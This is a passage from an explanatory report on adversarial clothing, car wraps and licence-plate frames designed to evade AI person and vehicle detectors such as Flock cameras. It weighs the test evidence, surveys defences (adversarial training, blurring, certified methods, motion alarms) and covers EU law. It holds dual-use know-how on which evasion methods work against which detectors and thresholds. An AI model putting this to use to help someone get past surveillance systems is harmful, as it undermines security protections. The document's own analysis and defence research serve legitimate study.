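It is easier to imagine a cause that affected all the walks. Some consumer cameras wait a few minutes between notifications, so several walks in quick succession may produce a single alert. The light may also have changed, or the reviewer may have taken a slightly different path. AntiAI also sells an $8 medical mask. If the camera also missed the reviewer when she wore the mask, the print is very unlikely to have been the reason, because a mask leaves the trunk and legs uncovered.

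She could have checked this by mixing the walks in patterned garments with walks in ordinary shirts, including some with loud prints. The review mentions no such shirts.

The garments failed in a second test. The reviewer used Google's Teachable Machine, a web tool for training simple models, to make a program that recognises body poses through a webcam, and it still detected her. Pose programs look for joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees, many of which a chest print doesn't cover. The webcam and the scene may also have differed from the Imou test, so the review can't show which difference mattered, only that the same clothes on the same person can work against one system and fail against another.

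### Who wore the patterns

The Mozilla review covers only one person's body, and academic studies have not done much better. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) summarises a 2020 review of how researchers had tested physical attacks. Clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the clothes were worn. Many papers gave readers no way to tell whether the results differed between people. The reviewers recommended that studies account for height, weight, body shape and mobility aids, and include varied real-world surroundings.

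Later studies have added few wearers. The tests by Hu, Zhang and Zhu and their colleagues each involved between two and five people. Such small groups may conceal differences between wearers, such as posture. The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues worked only about half as often when its wearer sat as when he ran on the spot, so it might have worked much less well for a wheelchair user than the published tests of standing people imply.

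The review, *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), treats the shortage as an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. Advocates who wanted to use adversarial techniques in dangerous situations had approached several of its authors. A protester who relies on a shirt that worked in tests with two graduate students takes a risk that nobody has measured. The review warns that publishing results without meaningful tests can contribute to discrimination and prosecution.

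In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tried designers' disguises against face recognition in real life and compared their findings with those of computing research. They concluded that computed changes to image files work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system. Tests of person detection have the same gap between image files and live cameras, although the task is different.

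### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock's standard cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their plates. Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that generates adversarial patterns and sells clothes printed with them. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his designs. On 7 August 2026, at DEF CON, he had the car driven past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told the news site TechCrunch, according to TechSpot. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software "logged nothing".

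The results in Donut Media's video were less impressive. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team also covered the windows, the camera failed to trigger.

Both accounts can be true if the windows were already covered on the drive that left no log entry, or if the video shows other drives. The published descriptions don't settle this, but they agree that parts of the car outside the pattern caused problems. Cluley mentions that the wheels were a challenge, and Carscoops says, without giving a source, that the camera looks at wheels and heat as well as general shape.

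According to Swearingen, the camera saves no picture unless it is at least 75% sure that it sees a car. This figure does not come from Flock. If he is right, the attack was easier than in most laboratory tests, because the pattern only had to lower a score of a little over 0.90 to just under 0.75, a loss of about one sixth. Even so, the pattern on the bodywork alone did not reliably lower the score that far.

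Covering the windows enlarged the pattern but also hid the glass, which may be one of the features the detector uses to recognise a car. The test therefore needed another drive with the whole car, windows included, wrapped in plain vinyl or an ordinary print. If the camera had missed that car too, the computed pattern would have contributed little. Carscoops mentions only the unwrapped car as a comparison.

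A single missed car is also weak evidence that an attack worked unless we know how often the camera fails anyway. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a report by the town of Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate is a different error from missing a car, and other towns may have better results. But a camera with such problems could plausibly miss a car occasionally even without an adversarial pattern on it.

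No independent party has confirmed the result. Donut Media helped wrap the car and was making a video. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report published before the video, described the evidence as one test on one camera, without an independent audit or raw logs. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* also notes that the camera's alert logs remain unpublished. Flock could check its own records, but in the same month it was answering journalists with an automatic message that its media team was taking a break, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026).

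Outsiders could run a better test with their own camera. Hindustan Times' *Flock Cameras Are Spreading Across America* reports that the security researcher Benn Jordan legally bought Flock cameras for his experiments. A tester could drive the same car past one fifty times, with and without the pattern, in sun and in shade, and publish every score.

### From a car to a person

Even with fifty drives, the Flock test would not show whether adversarial patterns work against people detection. A car is rigid, much larger than a person and always upright, so a pattern on its doors keeps its shape and covers many pixels. The test also used a plate reader, and Flock's Condor camera, which follows people, may have a different model, threshold and viewing distance.

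If a camera misses a car and draws no detection box, the car gets no entry in the database, so police can't search for it later or connect it with sightings elsewhere, according to Centrum.cz. But Flock's system also records make, model, colour, damage and modifications. If the wrap fails at just one camera, the operator has a picture of a very recognisable car and can search for its unusual paintwork.

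Max Harari's project targets the licence plate instead. According to The Blaze, he computes a grey pattern for the frame around the plate, leaving the characters uncovered and readable to people. A plate reader has to locate a plate before it can read it, and the pattern is meant to prevent that first step. Such a frame is far less conspicuous than a wrapped car, but a camera that also records the vehicle's colour and model could still store those.

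### What 31.7 million tests measured

According to Swearingen's site, noRecognition went through 31.7 million tests in about a year, or roughly one a second, a rate only software can reach. TechSpot describes the method as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a pattern, checks whether the detector still finds the covered object, and gradually learns which shapes and colours tend to confuse the detector.

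According to Assodigitale, the project says that its scores come from digital tests with simulated printing and filming, and that it has full access to the models. In the site's example, a detector finds a person in an ordinary T-shirt with a score of 0.89 but misses one in a printed garment at a threshold of 0.25. Swearingen gives a threshold of 0.75 for the Flock camera, so the digital tests were harder for the pattern in this respect, because it had to push the score below 0.25 to avoid detection.

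One of the tests used a detector that the project had extracted from an installed camera. The best pattern hid the person in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). This is useful evidence because the detector came from a product, so the project did not have to guess which detector to use as a stand-in. But the shirt existed only as an image, and in most studies that tested both digital and physical patterns, the patterns lost part of their effect when printed and worn.

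*DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand account on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my, says the project compares every pattern with a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts the effect the black garment has just by covering the body. It also says the project tests the patterns on people who were not in the images used to compute them. Both would be good practice, especially when picking the best of millions of candidates, because some will look good by luck. The site doesn't say how many of the 240 people the detector would have missed in plain black.

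The eleven target models listed are five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. If the list is correct, results on the six face models don't show whether a shirt hides the wearer's body from a detector.

In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he has beaten every model he tested, one at a time, but is still looking for a pattern that works across many models at once. His customers would need such a pattern, since they can't choose which cameras they pass. Several reports describe his results less carefully, saying that his patterns beat all eleven models.

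### The clothes on sale

Sellers of anti-surveillance clothing mostly test it themselves, using detectors that anyone can download. The Italian brand Cap_able knits its patterns into the fabric by a patented method, and its team of six checks them with YOLO, according to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*. Simon Weckert's demonstration, in which the "PERSON" box vanishes, also didn't use the detector from any commercial camera system.

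Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reports that noRecognition tests its generated clothing patterns against several surveillance models. Its first collection includes a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, with 50 pieces of each, and every piece has its own pattern. This makes it harder for camera makers to train their models on the designs, but it also means that a successful test of one shirt provides little evidence that another will work.

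Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet for the same reason. The precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat his best results and customers have to take his word for them.

Fast Company Middle East also reports that the size of the printed pattern is critical to whether it works. The maker can control the pattern's size on the cloth, but its size in the camera's picture depends on how far away the wearer is.

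Sales figures are not evidence that the clothes work, because buyers can't easily tell whether a street camera has detected the wearer. The available figures are also small. Cap_able told Business Insider that it had sold about 70 items at that point. Yelo Pomelo reported 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, but not all of its products relate to surveillance, according to Mozilla Foundation. The noRecognition campaign asked for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000. Some of these customers probably care more about making a statement than about avoiding detection, and would wear the clothes even if the pattern failed.

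### The sceptics of 2019

For its 2019 article *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*, Quartz asked several researchers about the shirts then on sale. Xue Lin, who co-wrote the T-shirt study by Xu and colleagues, said her team had optimized its design heavily and still had a success rate below 60%. She saw little reason to expect more from prints on shopping sites. Heikki Huttunen of the University of Tampere thought none of the designs on sale could fool current systems. He accepted that a properly designed shirt could make detection harder, but did not believe anybody was selling one.

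Huttunen's second argument was that once a shirt is on the market, a camera maker can film people wearing it, label them by hand and retrain the model, which he thought would take a few days at most. But he acknowledged that an attacker with access to the retrained model could then compute a new pattern.

Toon Goedemé, who had worked on the Leuven cardboard patch, thought the method could in principle produce a working patch for the neural networks in large commercial services such as those of Amazon and Microsoft. Quartz reports no test of those services.

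Lin's figure is out of date for research garments, since the clothes made by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues performed much better. But neither was tested against a commercial camera. Her doubt about shop designs has held up better. The strongest published evidence against it is the Mozilla review, in which several inexpensive garments got one woman past one camera undetected. The review gives no count of her walks past the camera and includes no ordinary prints for comparison.

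An older design gives some support to Huttunen's argument about time. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hairstyles against face detection. According to Assodigitale, he now warns that those looks no longer work. Face detection had switched to other methods by then, so the make-up may have failed without any manufacturer trying to counter it. A shirt could likewise stop working after a routine software update, and its owner would not be notified.

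### What opponents of cameras do

People who want to stop a Flock camera today mostly seem to attack the device itself. Mother Jones reports that a candidate for the House of Representatives in Tennessee allegedly shot at some of the cameras, and that satirical videos show viewers how to disable others. Hindustan Times mentions attacks with shotguns, spray paint and saws. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* (2026) describes a campaign from San Diego to Virginia that includes petitions and damage to cameras.

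Local governments have been some of the most effective opponents of the cameras. Dayton in Ohio and Evanston in Illinois covered their own Flock cameras with bin bags after deciding to end their contracts, according to a CNET article that SoylentNews reposted. The bags kept outside agencies from getting new footage until the cameras were removed. The advocacy group DeFlock counted at least 56 municipalities that had cancelled contracts, switched off cameras or rejected offers between January and August 2026, according to Mother Jones.

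A bag over the lens works against every detection model, in any light and at any distance. It requires no knowledge of the software and protects everyone who walks past. A garment protects only its wearer, and only if the pattern works against that camera. But the wearer doesn't have to touch or damage someone else's property, or wait for anyone to approve a change of policy. Because the two methods serve different aims, the popularity of paint and bin bags doesn't by itself prove that activists have tried patterns and found them useless.

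Successful use of an adversarial pattern would also be hard to find in the records. If a burglar's shirt worked, the camera would send no alert, and the case would look like any other missed detection. An investigator would notice the shirt only if the system had kept the footage and somebody watched it, and would then have to run the same software on the same walk in other clothes to learn whether the print had made a difference. A failed attempt would be easier to spot, because the police would have a picture and a reason to look at it. Incident reports would therefore tend to contain more failures than successes, and a lack of reported successes would be weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

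## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

One of the most effective recent defences combines a detector trained on attacked images with software that blurs suspicious areas of each image. In tests on image files, it raised Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) for people from 37% to 88% against a patch attack, but each image took 2.5 times as long to process. Even with this defence, patterned clothes lowered AP much more than the patch did. An owner who can't change the detector can add a motion alarm or another sensor, though the main drawback is false alarms.

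These figures come from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and includes it when computing the pattern. A defence that stops only existing patterns may still protect against a shop-bought shirt, but it offers much less protection against somebody who buys the same camera and extracts its software.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the training images so that the detector fails on them, then adjusts the detector so that it succeeds. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

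min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image, y the correct boxes, δ the change to the image and L the detector's error.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains the detector on images altered in two ways at once. The method places a square at random inside an object's box, with sides about 28% as long as the box's diagonal. On a person 100 pixels wide and 240 tall, the square is about 74 pixels wide. The method divides it into 64 smaller squares and alters only the half that most affect the detector's error. It also adds noise too faint to see to the whole image. About half of the objects get no square, so the detector also learns from ordinary ones.

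The faint noise was essential. Training with squares alone gave an AP of 35.4% against the Leuven type of patch and less than 2% against two patterned garments, no real improvement on an undefended detector. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8% against the patch and 20 to 25% against the garments, and choosing the most damaging small squares raised it further, to the values in the table below. Larger squares made the results worse in a related test, where doubling their width lowered AP against one garment from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because they covered too much of the person for the detector to learn anything.

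Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours with faint noise alone. *IPG* (2025) also warns that training takes much longer when it covers many patch sizes and shapes. The finished detector should run at its usual speed because only its parameters have changed, but Li and colleagues report no running time.

The method is harder to apply to the YOLO family, which many cameras use. It needs an adversarially trained backbone, and Li and colleagues found none available for YOLO. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv8 with a different backbone, using only faint noise. Its AP on unattacked INRIA photographs was 66%, while a Faster R-CNN trained the same way reached 96%. An owner is unlikely to accept such poor detection every day to stop a rare attack.

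### Blurring the suspicious parts

Zhang and colleagues' own defence looks for unusually strong contrast. It converts the image to grey and compares the brightness of four neighbouring pixels, a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower one:

h = (b + d − a − c) / 2, v = (c + d − a − b) / 2, g = (a + d − b − c) / 2,

F = √(h² + v² + g²).

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, F is 0.8 if the left pixels are at 0.9 and the right ones at 0.1. On a plain shirt, F is close to zero. The program averages F over neighbouring positions and blurs the places where the average exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the comparison on coarser versions of the image, with the limit adjusted, to find larger shapes.

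This also blurs boldly patterned but harmless shirts, which does little damage because the detector doesn't need the print to recognise a person. Looking for very coarse shapes is riskier, since it can blur a small, distant person completely. The program therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to heavily blurred, and merges the resulting boxes.

An attacker who knows the limit can keep the whole pattern within a narrow range of greys, so that the program never blurs it. This lowered AP to 58.8% when the detector had ordinary training. A detector trained on faint noise tolerates such weak patterns, and its AP stayed at 92.7%. The most damaging attack on the program and this detector together allowed full contrast but penalised patterns that the program would blur, and lowered AP to 88%.

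The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people under adaptive attacks. The results for PBCAT come from Li and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues. The texture and the camouflage are the 2022 and 2023 garments described earlier, worn here by rendered people.

| Defence | No attack | Leuven-type patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
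| Training with faint noise | 96.0% | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Blurring alone | 96.3% | 58.8% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Blurring and training with faint noise | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Blurring works much less well against garments if the detector itself has not had special training. Li and colleagues found the same for ten other defences, most of which search for a patch or filter its effects inside the network. None kept AP above 6% against either garment. (As before, AP doesn't show how many wearers would set off an alarm.)

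Patterns made without knowledge of the defence were far less effective at hiding people. Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors on 192 frames of people filmed in each garment, with three actors indoors and three outdoors. The undefended detector's AP was 0.2% for the texture and 5.9% for the camouflage. Training with faint noise alone raised these to 99% and 100%, and adding the blurring gave 100% for both. This is strong evidence that a defended product could detect people in existing designs, but the sample is small and the clothes weren't designed to beat the defence. Both papers share a senior researcher, Xiaolin Hu, with the papers that introduced the garments, so an independent test would be useful.

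On one desktop graphics card, blurring increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. At five images a second per camera, that card could serve eight cameras without blurring and three with it. A faster version uses a single blurred image and takes 23.3 milliseconds, but its AP against the patch was 78.9% instead of 88%.

Small devices have less computing power for such extra processing. *PatchBlock* (2026) cleans images on the device before a YOLOv4 detector searches them for people. Its reported running time on INRIA photographs ranged from 0.33 seconds on a powerful laptop to 1.38 seconds on a small Jetson computer. The paper describes this as feasible in real time. But if these are times per image, the Jetson could check only about seven images during a ten-second walk.

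### How other image defences compare

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They computed 94 patches on 11 detectors and pasted them into 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors' mean AP for people was 30.7%. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%.

PAD withstood adaptive attacks well because it relies on a large, complex segmentation model, but it needed about 30 seconds per image. In photographs of printed patches, it also tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them. NutNet was much faster but easier to attack. SAC was the fastest, but an adaptive attack bypassed it easily.

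SAC failed to find one patch that looks like an ordinary picture, leaving AP unchanged at 73.5%, though the patch itself was fairly weak. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences which learn what a patch looks like fail on patches unlike those in their training images. When they retrained SAC on their larger collection, its AP against a design missing from that collection rose from 4% to 71%, so a manufacturer could improve a defence a lot by using better training examples.

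The team also photographed 30 printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres away, at five light levels and from different angles. The defences worked better in brighter light, which is a drawback for cameras used mainly to monitor buildings at night. They were least effective when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

### A guarantee for one small patch

Some methods can prove that no patch of a stated size will hide a particular person in a test image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first to do so for object detectors. Its successor, described by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, works in four steps:

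1. Draw a fixed set of vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, cover one side and run the detector on the other, then do the reverse.
3. Delete boxes that repeat what the detector already found in the full image.
4. Merge the remaining boxes and add them to the result.

If a patch covers a man's chest and the image is cut along a horizontal line below it, the lower part shows his hips and legs but none of the patch. The patch can't affect the detector's result for that part, so if the detector recognises the man from his legs, no patch in that position can hide him, whatever is printed on it. The proof covers every patch position and counts a person as protected only if the detector finds at least part of him each time, which is enough for an intrusion alarm.

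Patterned trousers and a patterned shirt defeat this method, because nearly every half that shows the wearer also shows the pattern. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider one patch and exclude patches that cover the whole object.

The guarantee also covers only some people. DetectorGuard could protect about 10% of the objects in COCO photographs when the patch covered 1% of the image and lay far from the object. ObjectSeeker raised the share of protected objects by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one point.

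When Zheng and colleagues ran ObjectSeeker against an actual patch, it raised AP from 32.2% to 69.2% on YOLOv3 and from 43.7% to 71.5% on Faster R-CNN. NutNet reached 87.4% and 86.1% in the same test, but it offers no guarantee. Zheng and colleagues set ObjectSeeker to 30 lines, which requires processing at least 60 half-images plus the original. Processing them one after another at 22.5 milliseconds each would take about 1.4 seconds per frame. Protecting against several patches multiplies the work further.

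Newer research on defences with guarantees often concerns image classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), for example, tested its method on road signs and general photographs. The method doesn't have to find a small person in a large scene.

### Checks outside the detector

Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend several partial defences instead of a single remedy, because a method that works against one object or sensor often fails against another. One is to look for breaks in a person's track. People normally leave a scene through a door, a gate or the edge of the picture. If a track ends in the middle of an open yard and the tracker can't resume it, the system can send an alert.

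This rule would catch someone who switches on a heated shirt in full view, or whose pattern starts to work only halfway across the scene, but not someone whose pattern prevents a track from starting. People who disappear behind a parked van also trigger it. If 200 people cross a yard each day and the tracker loses 2% of them in the open, the rule adds four false alerts a day.

A second camera at a right angle to the first helps against a flat print, because at least one camera then views the print from outside the 30-degree range in which Zheng and colleagues' defences did worst. It helps less against a fully patterned garment.

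A thermal camera adds information that printed patterns can't easily change, although clothes with metal film have fooled both thermal and ordinary cameras. The system should send an alert when either sensor finds a person. If it requires both to agree, a person can evade it by hiding from just one. Radar measures distance and movement from radio echoes, so the colours of a shirt don't affect it. But it also picks up animals and vehicles, and each added sensor adds its own false alarms.

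### What a motion alarm catches and what it costs

For example, an alarm might guard a yard that should be empty from ten in the evening until six in the morning, and sound only after three detections in a row. If an intruder's shirt hides the wearer from the detector in 92.4% of frames, the alarm has a 99.7% chance of staying silent over ten independent frames, as calculated earlier.

The owner now adds a second rule. It reports any moving object that is at least as tall as a crouching adult and stays in the yard for two seconds, regardless of the detector's output. If 95% of people who cross the yard trigger this rule, the intruder's chance of avoiding an alert falls from 99.7% to about 5%.

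Suppose branches, headlights, cats and spiders on the lens cause 120 movements a night, and the limits on size and duration remove nine tenths of them, leaving 12 extra false alerts. Checking these for 15 seconds each takes a guard three minutes a night for one camera and an hour for twenty. If an intruder wearing such a shirt comes once in ten years, one camera produces about 43,800 false alerts for one additional catch. The rule also catches intruders whom the detector misses for ordinary reasons, such as fog or poor light, and such misses are probably far more common. The rule would be useless in a yard that is busy all night.

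A motion rule can also start a recording without sending an alert. Twelve 30-second clips a night at two megabits per second take up 90 megabytes. Continuous recording needs no trigger, but at the same quality it takes up 21.6 gigabytes a day, or about 650 gigabytes a month. Neither method stops the intruder, but both give the owner footage of him. Continuous recording captures everyone else who passes, too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better detectors could also make surveillance more intrusive.

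### How a buyer could test a camera

A buyer can test the complete product by having people walk past it and counting the alerts. The routes should include places where a pattern's appearance changes, such as the edge of a shadow or the step from a driveway onto grass, and end at the door the camera protects. Several people of different heights should walk each route in ordinary clothes, in a loud ordinary print and with the test object.

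The order should be random, so that a passing cloud doesn't affect only one set of clothes. Walkers should wait between runs until the camera is ready to send another notification. The buyer should repeat the test at night and leave the camera running at the same settings for a week to count false alerts.

If 30 walks in ordinary clothes produce 29 alerts and 30 walks with the test object produce 18, the object almost certainly made a difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand such tests. The buyer should also note when the first alert arrived on each walk, since an alert after the walker has reached the door may be too late.

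If a pattern made for a public detector gets people past the camera undetected, the product is vulnerable. A pass is less conclusive, because an attacker with access to the camera's own model might still compute a pattern that works. Only the manufacturer can easily test patterns computed from that model, so a buyer could ask whether it has done so and what it found.

Public test schemes offer limited help. The British Home Office's i-LIDS provides recorded scenes with the correct alarms marked, including scenes of people entering a fenced area that should be empty. Its original footage dates from the 2000s, before anyone had computed a patch against a person detector, so it can't contain one. Playing recordings into the software also leaves the camera untested. The public collection by Zheng and colleagues contains adversarial patches, but it consists of single images and doesn't test alarms.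 Dela Cruz and colleagues want future tests to cover time, distance, different cameras and sensors, and objects that the wearer can switch on.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their results by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, including adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. It doesn't prescribe a test, a patch size or a maximum failure rate.

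The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, systems that public authorities use to detect people in border control, and systems that monitor workers' behaviour and performance. An ordinary person detector in a shop or a private yard isn't on the list. One used to guard a power station might count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, depending on how regulators read the term.

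These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as a camera that stops a machine when a worker comes too close. An amendment has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
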